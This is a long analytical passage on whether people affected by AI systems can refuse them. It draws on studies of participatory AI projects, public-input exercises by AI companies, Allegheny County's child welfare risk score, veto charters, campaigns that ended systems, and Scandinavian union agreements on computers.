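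A council that can veto one vendor could reject a company with a bad record, but the agency could then buy a similar score elsewhere. If no other company can supply the system, vetoing that vendor also rejects scoring. Otherwise, the council can reject scoring only if its power covers any system that does the same job, including one the agency builds. Somebody independent would have to decide what counts as the same job, or the agency could rename the score a "prioritisation aid" and start again.

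A vote after the agency has signed a contract is harder to classify. According to Pandey and Saxena, the Detroit police obtained face recognition under a 2017 contract that the city council had not approved, and the council voted on the contract in 2020, after years of use. A late vote can still be binding, but the voters face a different choice. Suppose an agency signs a contract for a $900,000 risk score and would still owe $600,000 if it cancelled. A parent who thinks the score is worth $500,000 would have voted against it before the signing. Afterwards, cancelling saves only $300,000, so the same parent would vote to keep it. The parents have the power to reject the score's continued use, but the agency has given them a financial reason not to. It could have avoided this by signing a contract that took effect only if the parents approved.

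## How often participants may say no

Few AI projects seem to give participants any power to reject the system, though the fullest count dates from 2023. Delgado and colleagues found 80 papers in computing and AI conference proceedings about designing an AI system with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 people who had written at least one of them. All 80 teams had asked people about the user interface, such as how the system should explain its results, but they rarely let people influence anything more fundamental.

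| What the project teams did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Sought a better user experience | 80 of 80 |
| Let stakeholders help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| Let stakeholders influence the model, for example which features it used | 8 of 80 |
| Chose the participants themselves | 74 of 80 |
| Asked participants for their preferences or values | 68 of 80 |
| Did so only once | 57 of those 68 |
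| Involved community members from beginning to end | 3 of 80 |

In a typical project, the organisers chose participants, asked what they preferred and didn't consult them again. The interviewees mostly blamed this on a lack of time and money. Those in companies had to meet management targets, and academics needed to publish quickly and find funding for their students. A team under these pressures has little reason to offer participants a choice that could end the project.

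The most important figure here, the number of projects that let stakeholders rule out AI as a solution, is uncertain. In the openly archived version of the paper, Delgado and colleagues report that none of the 80 projects did. In a February 2024 summary, two of the team put the figure at 5%, or four projects, and don't explain the difference. The summary also gives 94% as the share of projects whose teams chose the participants, although 74 out of 80 is 92.5%, so it may use a slightly different count or contain mistakes. On either figure, at least 76 of the 80 projects did not let participants rule out AI.

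### Why rejected projects are missing

Delgado and colleagues explain the zero by noting that the teams had defined their work as AI projects from the start. Delgado and colleagues' own selection rule had a similar effect, because a paper qualified only if it described the design of an AI system. A team whose participants had talked it out of using AI would have had no system to describe, and might have published the work as a study of something else or not at all. Stapleton and colleagues' child welfare workshops on whether agencies should use risk scores would probably not have qualified, because they did not involve designing a system.

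But this selection effect can't explain the whole result, because some participants who could have ruled out AI would have accepted it. Suppose that 100 teams start projects, that 20 of them let participants rule out AI, and that participants do so in half of those 20. That leaves 90 projects, of which ten (11%) offered the choice. At that rate, a sample of 80 papers would include about nine that offered it, but Delgado's team found four at most. Some authors may have offered the choice without mentioning it in their papers. Otherwise, either participants nearly always rejected AI when they could, or few teams gave them the choice. The second explanation fits the interviews better, because people who had run these projects said that whether to use AI was often not open to discussion.

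### Newer evidence

People still use this count to describe current practice. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, cites "a recent review of 80 participatory AI initiatives", which appear to be the same 80. The article also reports from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines that control often returns after the launch to whoever built or commissioned a system, even when a community has had a large part in designing it. The writer's team is working on a crisis reporting system in Malawi in which community councils would oversee deployment and changes to the model. Travel, translation and pay for the councils cost more than typical AI budgets allow.

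Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied commercial projects in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They first reviewed guidance on responsible AI from 29 governments, international bodies and other non-commercial organisations, 26 of which recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Only 11% of those surveyed said they involved stakeholders to give agency to the people a system affects, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs. Although 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved any such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%.

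The most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype testing and usability testing. By the time there is a prototype to test, somebody has usually decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective together with users or other affected people. Three had used outsiders' views to check whether to pursue an objective that management had set, which comes close to asking whether the system should exist. Management still made the decision in these cases, and one interviewee reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

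Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 through an online platform that pays people to take part in research, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The interviewees volunteered to talk about involving stakeholders and were probably keener on it than most of their colleagues, so the ten interviews may make companies look more open than they are.

A newer catalogue, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), maps 131 participatory AI projects and classes 39 as community-led and only 6 as public consultations. In 85 projects, people helped formulate the problem. These results look more encouraging, but Mushkani included only projects whose documents described some way for participants to influence decisions, which excluded many of the weak exercises that Delgado's team had counted. Mushkani therefore warns against using the numbers to estimate how common each kind of participation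 is. Every project also had to develop, deploy or maintain an AI system, so projects whose participants had rejected AI would again be missing. The catalogue shows that people can take part from the beginning, but not how many of the 85 project teams would have accepted that the problem didn't need AI.

Only nine of Mushkani's projects involved people in developing the model. The Scandinavian cases in *Participatory AI* show the same lack of involvement. Researchers alone chose the technical methods for a manufacturing project, and farmers had no say in the architecture of an agricultural model. If people are to have the power to reject a system, their absence from model development matters less than the failure to discuss the system's purpose, because they can turn down a model without knowing how to design one.

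### What AI companies have asked the public

The companies that make general-purpose models have also asked for public input, usually from more people than would fit in a workshop. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a partner organisation invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on one another's statements and add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with enough support into a list of principles and trained a small test model to follow them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and was about as capable. The researchers knew of no earlier language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

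Participants therefore helped to decide how a test model behaved, but had no way to decide whether there should be a chatbot. "Don't build it" is not a rule for a chatbot, and the moderators, who removed irrelevant statements, might well have removed it. One participant proposed that "AI should not give advice", which would have ruled out much of what chatbots do, but too few participants agreed. The organisers had also admitted only people who said they had recently talked and read about generative AI, because in trials other people had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. This was practical, but it probably excluded many people who wanted nothing to do with the technology.

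Anthropic's staff wrote the principles that the company now uses. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models among the contributors and thank colleagues and external reviewers, but don't credit a public vote.

OpenAI first funded ten outside teams to try out methods of public participation. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes some of these methods, including AI moderators for focus groups and chatbots that asked people follow-up questions. The company later ran its own exercise on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts that the company had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and gave their reasons. Researchers and AI models used the results to draft changes to the Spec. Internal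 reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The participants in this exercise made no direct decisions. Like the San Francisco parents who ranked schools, they could rank the options but couldn't replace them. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped their answers and that it didn't ask them whether the drafts matched what they had meant. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

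Only one of the companies' exercises let participants answer "no AI". Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey in late 2025 that asked nearly 52,000 Americans how much AI involvement they wanted in 14 kinds of work task. For most of these tasks, a majority wanted none in their own jobs. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. But Anthropic had not tied the survey to any decision, so these refusals had no direct effect.

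It would be odd to give a thousand people chosen by a company a veto over a chatbot that anyone can choose not to use. The exercises are a reasonable way to find out how people want such a chatbot to behave, but they don't show that the public has accepted the use of the same model in a benefits office, where claimants may have no alternative.

### Participation-washing

*Participation-washing* means presenting an exercise as participation when it gives participants no real influence. A company that surveys people and describes the exercise as a survey isn't doing this. Amsterdam wasn't doing it either when it consulted its Participation Council and changed the welfare model as a result, but it would have been if it had then cited the council's involvement as evidence that benefit recipients supported the pilot.

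Sloane et al. (2022) distinguish three forms of participation in machine learning, which Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, summarise as follows.

- *Participation as work.* People produce or label the data that developers use to train and test models. Some earn a little for it, and others do it unpaid while using a website, often without any acknowledgement.
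- *Participation as consultation.* Designers hold workshops or other short events to find out what people need.
- *Participation as justice.* Designers and communities form long partnerships to deal with the underlying causes of harm. This is rare.

The effect of a refusal depends on the kind of participation. A data labeller can stop working, but the company can hire somebody else. People at a workshop can say that they don't want the system, and the organisers can ignore them. Partners are more likely to be listened to, but even they can't stop the project unless the partnership has a rule like the one Bondi and colleagues recommend, which lets community representatives end it.

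Partnerships also demand more of people. Lupetti and colleagues point out that researchers and participants often sustain this work with their own time, money and emotional effort, and ask how it can continue after the funding ends. Their paper introduces a panel discussion and contains no new data, but this burden makes ignoring a participant's refusal seem worse. A parent who spends two years in a partnership gives up much more than one who spends ten minutes on a survey that nobody reads.

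### The legibility trap

An agency's records of a consultation can also suggest more agreement than there was. Pandey and Saxena call this the *legibility trap* and say it filters out foundational dissent, a term from Haque and co-authors (2024). Legibility is an idea from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify social life into standard categories so that officials can administer it. Pandey and Saxena argue that the trap exists wherever three conditions hold.

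1. An agency can account only for what it has recorded.
2. It chooses the categories for its records before anyone takes part, for example in procurement documents or reporting forms.
3. The objections that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to deploy the system, don't fit those categories.

Suppose a child welfare agency gives its note-takers a form with boxes for accuracy, privacy and ease of use. A mother says that being poor is not neglect and that the agency should stop scoring poor families. The form has no box for that objection, so the note-taker ticks "privacy" and writes "concerned about use of benefit records". The agency then tightens access to those records. Everyone has acted in good faith, but the file now lists her concern as addressed and does not record that she wanted the scoring to stop.

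Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents: eight about the family risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven about police face recognition in Detroit, and seven about surveillance rules in Oakland. Each researcher read all the documents and applied five codes. They illustrate the codes with the passage in Allegheny County's 2019 FAQ about six project meetings. The FAQ also calls community engagement a priority.

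| Code | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether community members appear in quotations, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all | The county speaks, and no family member does |
| Input language | The words for what people contributed, such as "feedback" or "refusal" | "Priority" and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | The words that justify the agency's decisions | None here, though other passages cite accuracy |
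| Structural position | Where the community's contribution appears | In a prominent place, but only as procedure |
| Absence markers | What people said elsewhere that the official text leaves out | Anything that people said at the meetings |

The method depends heavily on interpretation. The two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed. They chose the three cases for their differences, but all come from places in the United States with organised opposition, so the study can't show how common the trap is.

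The absence code needs particular care because an official document leaves out almost everything people have said. Pandey and Saxena therefore planned to include one community group's document for each case, to compare with the official ones. But the county produced or commissioned all eight Allegheny documents, and the evidence that something is missing from them comes from academic research outside the collection.

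Detroit doesn't fit the theory very well either. Opponents spoke against face recognition in public before the city council voted to continue the contract. They lost because the council voted against them, and better records would not have changed the result. Pandey and Saxena reply that the council treated a protest about racial injustice as one preference among others. That may be so, but their complaint is more about how councillors weighed the objection than about how anyone recorded it.

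They also say their argument would be refuted by a case where good co-design alone, without outside legal authority, made an agency accountable for a deployed public system. They found no such case. But this test, like the count of 80 papers, misses some of the most successful refusals, because no system is deployed when participants persuade an agency to drop its plan.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to changes in an AI system or its governance. Such a ledger might omit a refusal that an agency ignored, because the refusal changed nothing. Pandey and Saxena doubt that more detailed records help if an agency still chooses the categories in advance. Yet they also want agencies to publish any demands for non-deployment, which suggests that an official form can record refusals if it includes a category for them.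 Such a record wouldn't stop a system, but it would make it harder for the agency to claim that nobody had objected.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County decide which hotline reports of suspected child mistreatment to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score for the family's risk. The county invited bids for the tool in 2014 and began using it in August 2016. It commissioned an ethics review and several evaluations, and its officials described the process as a model of responsible AI governance. They published a lot about it, which is partly why Pandey and Saxena could study the case.

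According to the evaluation of how the county introduced the tool, the people consulted included the agency's managers, supervisors and caseworkers, as well as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The county held three of the six project meetings early on, to get feedback from "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena found no mention in the documents of participants from families the tool would score. They conclude that "community" in the county's documents meant the professionals who work with families. Some members of the advocacy groups may have been through an investigation themselves, but if so, the county didn't record it.

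The families' objection to treating poverty as a sign of risk comes from separate research by Brown and co-authors (2019), which Pandey and Saxena cite. Benefits records cover families who receive benefits but not richer ones, so a score that draws on such records may count a sign of poverty as a sign of danger. Changing how the score appears on a caseworker's screen would not answer this objection.

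Brown's study came out three years after the county began using the tool and two years after the ethics review, so neither the original decision nor the review could have taken it into account. Later documents, including the county's 2024 evaluation, could have. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote Brown's study, was also lead author of the 2017 report on how the tool was developed, so at least one of the tool's developers knew what the families had said. But she knew it from a research paper, and the county didn't have to reply to that.

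The ethics reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, defended the tool for its accuracy. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument for predicting risk, and saw serious ethical problems in not using it. This is a good argument if staff have to judge the risk to children anyway, because with a less accurate method they would leave more children in danger and investigate more families needlessly.

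But the argument only compares ways of making a prediction, while the families were objecting to what the county treats as risk. If investigators already scrutinize poor families more closely, they will record more problems in those families, and a model trained on those records can predict the next recorded problem quite accurately. Its accuracy would then partly result from the practice the families opposed. Dare and Gambrill could reply that ignoring poverty would not make any child safer. That is a serious answer that belongs in a debate about whether to score families, but Pandey and Saxena found no such debate in the official documents.

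The 2024 evaluation measured the tool's accuracy and the racial gap in which reports staff chose to investigate. Earlier independent research by Cheng and co-authors (2022) found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9% by looking at each case more broadly and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. Supporters can cite this as proof that people remain in charge, while critics can cite it as proof that the score needs constant correction. Staff could make these corrections because they had discretion over each report, but families had no comparable way to refuse a score.

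## Deciding within a project not to build

Families in Allegheny County had no way to refuse the risk score, but the county could have decided not to have one before it invited bids. Whoever commissions a system can nearly always drop it. *Non-development* means deciding not to build a proposed system, and *abandonment* means stopping the development or use of one already begun. Several guides help project teams consider these options, and some researchers want to include residents or outside representatives in the decision.

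### Guides that raise the question

Most toolkits for responsible AI are for teams that have already decided to build something. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) offer public agencies questions to discuss before they make that decision. They trace many failures of AI in child welfare, criminal justice and public health to early decisions, such as how an agency defined the problem. They designed the guidebook with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four US public agencies and three advocacy groups. Its questions cover the system's goals and intended use, social and legal considerations, the limits of the data and models, and how the organisation would govern the system.

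A child welfare agency that used the guidebook might discover in an afternoon that its records show which families people report, not which children are in danger. It could then drop the score before spending anything on software. PACT's guiding questions would lead to that decision less directly, because they are written on the assumption that there will be a project.

But the guidebook only structures a discussion, and the agency's leaders still decide. A caseworker may also find it hard to tell a director that the director's project is unnecessary. Chappidi and Singh's *To Build or Not to Build?* cites a related study by Kawakami's team, which found that frontline workers' concerns often differed from those of more powerful colleagues. The study also found that pressure from outside organisations strongly influenced agencies' decisions about AI, and the guidebook's questions, however good,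 do little about either problem.

Luke Jordan gives blunter advice in *Don't Build It*, his guide for the MIT Governance Lab about building "civic technology", meaning technology that helps people deal with government. Before writing it, he founded Grassroot, a South African platform for community organisers that reached 2.5 million users. The guide covers hiring developers and planning budgets, but in MIT GOV/LAB's *A conversation with Luke Jordan*, he says the main lesson is that "people just shouldn't". An early test in his slides for the guide (2021) is whether people are already trying to do what the technology is meant to help them do. If nobody is trying to report potholes, for example, an app for reporting them will probably fail.

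This test works well when the people who use a system are also the people it affects, but not for a family risk score. Child welfare staff already try to pick out the families in which a child is most at risk, so the score passes the test even if every family objects. Jordan wrote for teams and managers, and leaves the decision to them. The reason given in MIT Governance Lab's *Don't Build It* (2021) is that software has no guardrails of its own against "building what should not be built", so an organisation's leaders have to provide them.

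The most elaborate of these procedures comes from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* to the Council of Europe, which was drafting legal rules on AI. The project team first describes its plans, identifies stakeholders and fills in a digital questionnaire, which generates a report on the risks. The team and the stakeholders then assess how the system could affect people's rights and plan how to reduce the harm. Finally, the team assembles evidence that it has met goals such as safety and fairness.

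As part of the assessment, the team considers whether an AI system is the right approach at all. Stakeholders can argue that it isn't, but the team decides how and how much to involve them, and nobody outside the team can require it to agree. The later steps, such as planning how to reduce the system's harms, apply only if the project continues.

All three guides could help a sincere manager avoid a bad project, but they can't protect anyone from a manager who has already decided. They also help only if somebody notices that there is a decision to make. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI, so they bought it or used free products. Employees could often acquire free or cheap tools without the checks that usually apply to city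 purchases. In such a city, a guide to deciding whether to build might go unread because the city doesn't build AI. Employees would need to ask whether to adopt a system at every purchase and whenever a vendor offers a free trial.

### Asking people what happens without the system

Members of the public can also consider whether a system should exist. *Particip-AI* (Mun et al., 2024) collected views from 295 people of varied backgrounds. Participants suggested uses for AI, considered what harms and benefits might follow from developing or not developing a particular use, and then judged whether developers should go ahead.

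People's views about the effects of *not* developing a use significantly predicted their final judgment. Some participants worried about techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social problems as if technology could solve them, but participants also feared losing benefits if nobody built certain systems. A survey with questions only about a system's risks would miss part of what people consider. Parents judging a family risk score, for example, would want to know how caseworkers will choose which reports to investigate without it. This is another reason to specify a definite alternative in the "no system" option on a ballot.

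The finding is a correlation, and some people may have decided first and then imagined consequences to match. The participants were also judging hypothetical uses, and no developer had agreed to follow their decisions. The study is better evidence of how people reason about not building a system than of how often they would choose not to build one.

### Stages and pauses in Montréal

Mushkani's work on a "Right to AI" tries to give residents decision-making power. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) sets out rules for city systems that score streets from photographs or generate pictures of how a street might look after a redesign. Under these rules, residents participate through "decision authority at defined gates" instead of commenting after the event. A project needs permission to continue at each of five gates, and each gate has its own reasons for pausing the project.

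| Stage | What needs permission | One reason to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Starting the design | The project reduces disputed values to a single score |
| Design | Building or buying the system | People have no way to challenge its results |
| Implementation | Running a pilot | Error rates are unacceptable for some groups or areas |
| Deployment | Continuing or expanding | Complaints suggest systematic harm |
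| Maintenance | Renewing, revising or ending the system | The model's behaviour has drifted |

Residents would sit in standing groups called deliberative cells. Each cell would keep a public register of which qualities of a street the city may score, which ones people still disagree about, and what the city may not do with the results. A cell could also recommend that the city pause a system or return to an earlier version. Council committees would authorise high-impact uses and changes of scope, and any resident could start a review by complaining.

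The residents' authority is therefore strongest over particular uses. In Mushkani's worked example, a cell records that the city may not reuse street scores for anything close to law enforcement. If the police later asked for the scores, the city would need fresh authorisation. But the cell only advises on whether the system should exist, and councillors make the decision. The listed reasons for a pause do not include residents finding the system unnecessary. A cell that would rather spend the money on benches could say so at the first gate, but would have to persuade a committee.

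That may be the right arrangement for street scores, because they concern everybody in the city and voters can remove councillors but not members of a cell. It still transfers less power than the phrase "decision authority" suggests.

Mushkani tested ways of collecting residents' judgments in a three-year collaboration with community organisations and city partners. In one study, 28 residents described what makes a street inclusive, and 12 people rated 120 photographs. A model trained on the ratings explained 89% of the variation in ratings of photographs not used in training, and the researchers used it to score 45,000 street images. But photographs don't show harassment or how the police behave, so Mushkani treats the resulting map as evidence that residents can dispute.

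In the other study, which *The urban right to AI* describes as two years of work with 30 community organisations, residents compared pairs of AI-generated pictures of public spaces and either chose one or answered "neutral". The researchers adjusted an image model to fit these choices, then asked residents to compare its pictures with the original model's. In 2,100 comparisons, residents preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and answered "neutral" 1,100 times.

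The adjusted model wins 70% of the comparisons if neutral answers are excluded and a third if they are included. Excluding them is similar in effect to leaving "no system" off a ballot, although a neutral answer isn't a rejection, since the pictures may look alike or the person may be tired. Training also excluded neutral answers, because the method could use only preferences for one picture or the other.

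Neither study tested the gates, the cells or the power to pause a system. Mushkani presents these as a proposal and leaves open whether a city would ever use such a power.

### Five votes out of eight

Sahoo and colleagues propose vetoes over military and surveillance uses of AI research, and they include a sample charter for a university committee. The committee has eight members: three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and one legal expert. Five votes are enough to stop a transfer or deployment. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative can start a case. The committee then has 30 days to deliberate and must publish its decision. Researchers can appeal to a separate board, which may reverse a veto because of a procedural or factual error. The committee reconsiders every veto once a year.

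The two community representatives can't veto anything alone, because they need three of the other six votes. Suppose the university would earn a large licence fee from a surveillance company, and the three researchers vote together to let the deal through. The veto then succeeds only if both ethicists and the legal expert join the community representatives. The representatives also can't prevent a veto they oppose, since the other six members can cast the five votes needed.

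The two community representatives' votes still make a difference. Suppose each of the other six members is equally likely to vote for or against a veto, independently. If both representatives support the veto, it needs three more votes and passes in 42 of the 64 possible combinations, or 66%. If both oppose it, it needs five of the other six votes and passes in only 7 combinations, or 11%. Real committee members influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the voting rule. The right to start a case may matter as much as the votes, because the university must then consider the objection and publish an answer.

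The charter could give the community representatives more power without adding seats. At present, a deal goes ahead unless five members vote to stop it. The ethics boards that review medical research, which Sahoo and colleagues cite as a model, must approve a study before it can begin. If a deal likewise needed five votes in favour, any four members could block it, and the community representatives would need two allies instead of three. To let them stop a deal without allies, the charter would need a rule that a deal fails whenever both of them vote against it.

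In principle, Sahoo and colleagues want community objections to "block projects rather than merely inform them" and affected people to hold the veto directly. Their sample charter gives affected people a quarter of the votes. They support the proposal with precedents from other fields, such as research ethics and export controls, not with a trial.

### How campaigns end a system

Organisations do drop AI systems, usually without a committee of this kind. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against particular systems, 16 of them outside the United States. At the time of the study, 24 of the systems had been abandoned in at least one place. The researchers used news reports, court papers and other public documents to identify six phases, which can overlap or repeat.

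- *Discovery.* People learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
- *Diagnosis.* Critics investigate. When Missouri planned to use an algorithm to allocate home care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients.
- *Dissemination.* Critics tell a wider public, through the press, social media or protests.
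- *Dialogue.* The organisation responds. After a user reported harmful advice from the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, a vice-president accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it.
- *Decision.* The organisation repairs the system, leaves it alone or drops it, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
- *Death.* The organisation withdraws the system and deals with the consequences, or fails to. Most organisations did not reconsider decisions that they had already made with the system's help.

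Organisations themselves chose to end most of the abandoned systems, often after publicity. Oregon's human services department had been working on a child welfare risk score for four years when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. One of the state's US senators immediately contacted the department with questions about racial bias, and two weeks after the story appeared, the department decided to stop. Families in Oregon got the result that some parents elsewhere had asked for in workshops, but they got it through a journalist and a senator.

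Courts took much longer. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care for many disabled people, and one of them wrote asking the state to turn it off and go back to human assessors. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after losing in court. In Idaho, lawyers for people in a similar position spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments and other organisations use on people. Customers usually know they are using a product, and they can complain publicly or stop using it. People may not know that an agency has scored them. Without a power to reject a system, the people who most need that power therefore tend to wait longest for the system to be abandoned.

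When a city rejects an AI system, it may protect only its own residents, because the vendor can still sell to other cities. Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol, and a month later the company renamed itself Geolitica. It had contracts with dozens of other cities, many of which it had not disclosed. Another police technology company later bought some of its intellectual property.

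The 24 abandonments out of 40 cases don't show that 60% of campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. They also relied on public explanations, and suspect that some organisations had other reasons for stopping, such as pressure from shareholders.

### Why organisations stop

Chappidi and Singh studied why organisations abandoned AI systems, whether or not anyone had campaigned against them. They searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 described the organisation's response with a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped". The researchers excluded 52 of these, for example because the organisation had only updated the system or had later brought it back, which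 left 91 abandonments. Of these, 77 came after deployment, about 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot.

They also surveyed 28 people who design, develop or deploy AI. These practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, and five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped. The table shows how often each kind of reason came up.

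| Reason for stopping | Public incidents (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

A case could have several reasons, and the survey column includes the five systems that continued. Some counts differ slightly in the text of *To Build or Not to Build?*, which gives 48 public incidents involving stakeholder feedback instead of 45. Feedback contributed to about half of the public cases on either count.

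This feedback was mostly anger on social media, criticism from advocacy groups and reports by journalists or think tanks. The same category would include participants who told a developer in a workshop not to build something, but they don't account for most of it. The figure shows that organisations often respond to public pressure, but it is little evidence of whether they listen to people they have invited to take part.

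In the survey, the reasons were more ordinary. One team that wanted to identify high-risk labour operations stopped because it was hard to get reliable data on which vessels had broken the rules. Other teams found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work. Several respondents expected their organisations to try again when they had more time or staff, so stopping for lack of resources doesn't mean an organisation has concluded that the system is unnecessary.

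Chappidi and Singh suggest that costs may persuade organisations where ethical arguments fail. A parents' group might follow this advice by telling a child welfare agency what a risk score will cost to maintain, instead of arguing that poverty is not neglect. That could work, but it leaves the agency free to accept the next score that a vendor offers at a low price, even though the objection about poverty applies whatever the price.

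The five systems that continued were tools for summarising policy news, predicting software bugs, managing security weaknesses, extracting details from leases and detecting disease outbreaks. The respondent who worked on the lease tool had warned the client about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Staff, much like people at a consultation, can thus know things that the decision-maker doesn't and still be unable to stop the project. The managers and clients might describe these events differently, and 28 volunteers are not enough to show how often this happens.

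Few respondents reported any formal process for deciding whether to build. Something like the Situate AI Guidebook would have given the rest one, though it might not have changed the outcome for the lease tool, since the client had already heard the warning.

### Refusals that leave no public trace

The database undercounts AI systems rejected before deployment, so its 77 abandonments after deployment make early rejection look rarer than it is. People add entries about harm and controversy, which systems that were never built have usually not caused. Reporters tend to cover only the more mature systems. Early projects also have fewer documents, and the practitioners in the survey were more willing to describe projects that had continued than ones that had stopped.

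The distortion could be large. Suppose that organisations propose 100 systems, drop 30 before building them, deploy the other 70, and later withdraw 7 of those after public complaints. Early refusals make up 30 of the 37 decisions to stop, or 81%. If newspapers report all 7 withdrawals but only one early refusal, a database built from those reports will contain 8 cases, 7 of them (88%) after deployment. That is close to the 85% that Chappidi and Singh found, although most refusals in the example came early.

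Nobody knows the true proportion. Many of the abandoned projects in the survey ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data, which suggests that early refusals are common, but few of these seem to have been refusals by affected people. A count of early abandonments would need to record who objected as well as when the project stopped. Otherwise, a project that ended because parents rejected it would look the same as one that ended because an engineer resigned.

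It is hard to find documented cases in which people invited to help design an AI system ended the project by rejecting it. According to Data & Society (2023), public participation in other fields has led to the rejection of proposals that community members did not support. In the closest AI examples, affected people organised their own opposition before anyone had used the system on them.

Missouri dropped its home care algorithm before using it. The state had published its plans in advance, which gave legal aid groups and nurses time to work out what would happen to patients. At Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, the landlord wanted to install face recognition to control entry. Residents protested outside and worked with a legal group to oppose the plan, and the landlord gave it up. In both cases the opponents knew about the system early enough to stop it, but they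 had no veto and depended on the state or the landlord giving way.

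## Unions and Indigenous bodies that can withhold agreement

The Missouri patients and the Brooklyn tenants had to find allies after they heard about a system. A trade union already has members, money and staff when an employer proposes new software, and in some countries the law requires the employer to deal with it. An Indigenous people may have its own council, its own land and sometimes its own radio station. Developers didn't set up these bodies, so they can't pick the members or close the bodies down. But independence alone doesn't give these bodies the power to stop a system. Scandinavian unions won rights over computers at work during the 1970s, but most of these were rights to be informed about systems and discuss them.

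### What Scandinavian unions could block

In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the country's largest, set out to learn how computers would affect its members' jobs. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist, and Olav Terje Bergo worked with it to study planning, control and data processing in firms from the employees' side, as *Designing Democracy* recounts. In *The Trade Unions*, Nygaard and Bergo (1975) describe the study as the first major research project in Norway that a union had run without employers. The union could therefore choose its own questions. According to Bauhaus Dessau, similar projects followed in Sweden from 1975 and Denmark from 1977, and participatory design grew out of them.

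The Norwegian work led to agreements between unions and employers about computer systems. The Press's *Agreements on new technology 'still few'* (1980) reports that a seminar audience in New Zealand heard that such agreements covered 90% of Norwegian workplaces. Nygaard told the seminar that their main provisions gave employees the right to be informed about new systems, to be retrained and to take part in developing the systems, but he did not list a right to refuse a system.

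LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1982*, a later version of the agreements between Norway's union federation and its employers' confederation, has a supplement on technology and computer-based systems. For example, a shipyard that wanted software to plan its welding jobs had to tell the union's representatives early enough for them to comment before it carried out its decision, and in language that a non-specialist could follow. The welders could elect a special representative, who was entitled to training and to see all the documents about the equipment and programs. If the yard later wanted to use the software to compare welders' speed, it had to discuss that with the union first.

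After these discussions, the yard could do both. Disputes about what the agreement meant could go to the Labour Court, but the union couldn't strike while the agreement was in force. The same document gave unions a much stronger position on pay. A firm could base wages on formal job scoring only if both sides wanted it, and if they then couldn't agree on the pay grades, the old pay scheme stayed in place for the rest of the agreement. Both sides evidently knew how to write a rule that required consent for a change, but they didn't write one for computers.

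The right to take part did last. A section of Norway's Working Environment Act sets out how employers must arrange work and involve staff. Slides for the University of Oslo's *Participatory Design* (2022) trace that section to Nygaard's agreements with the unions.

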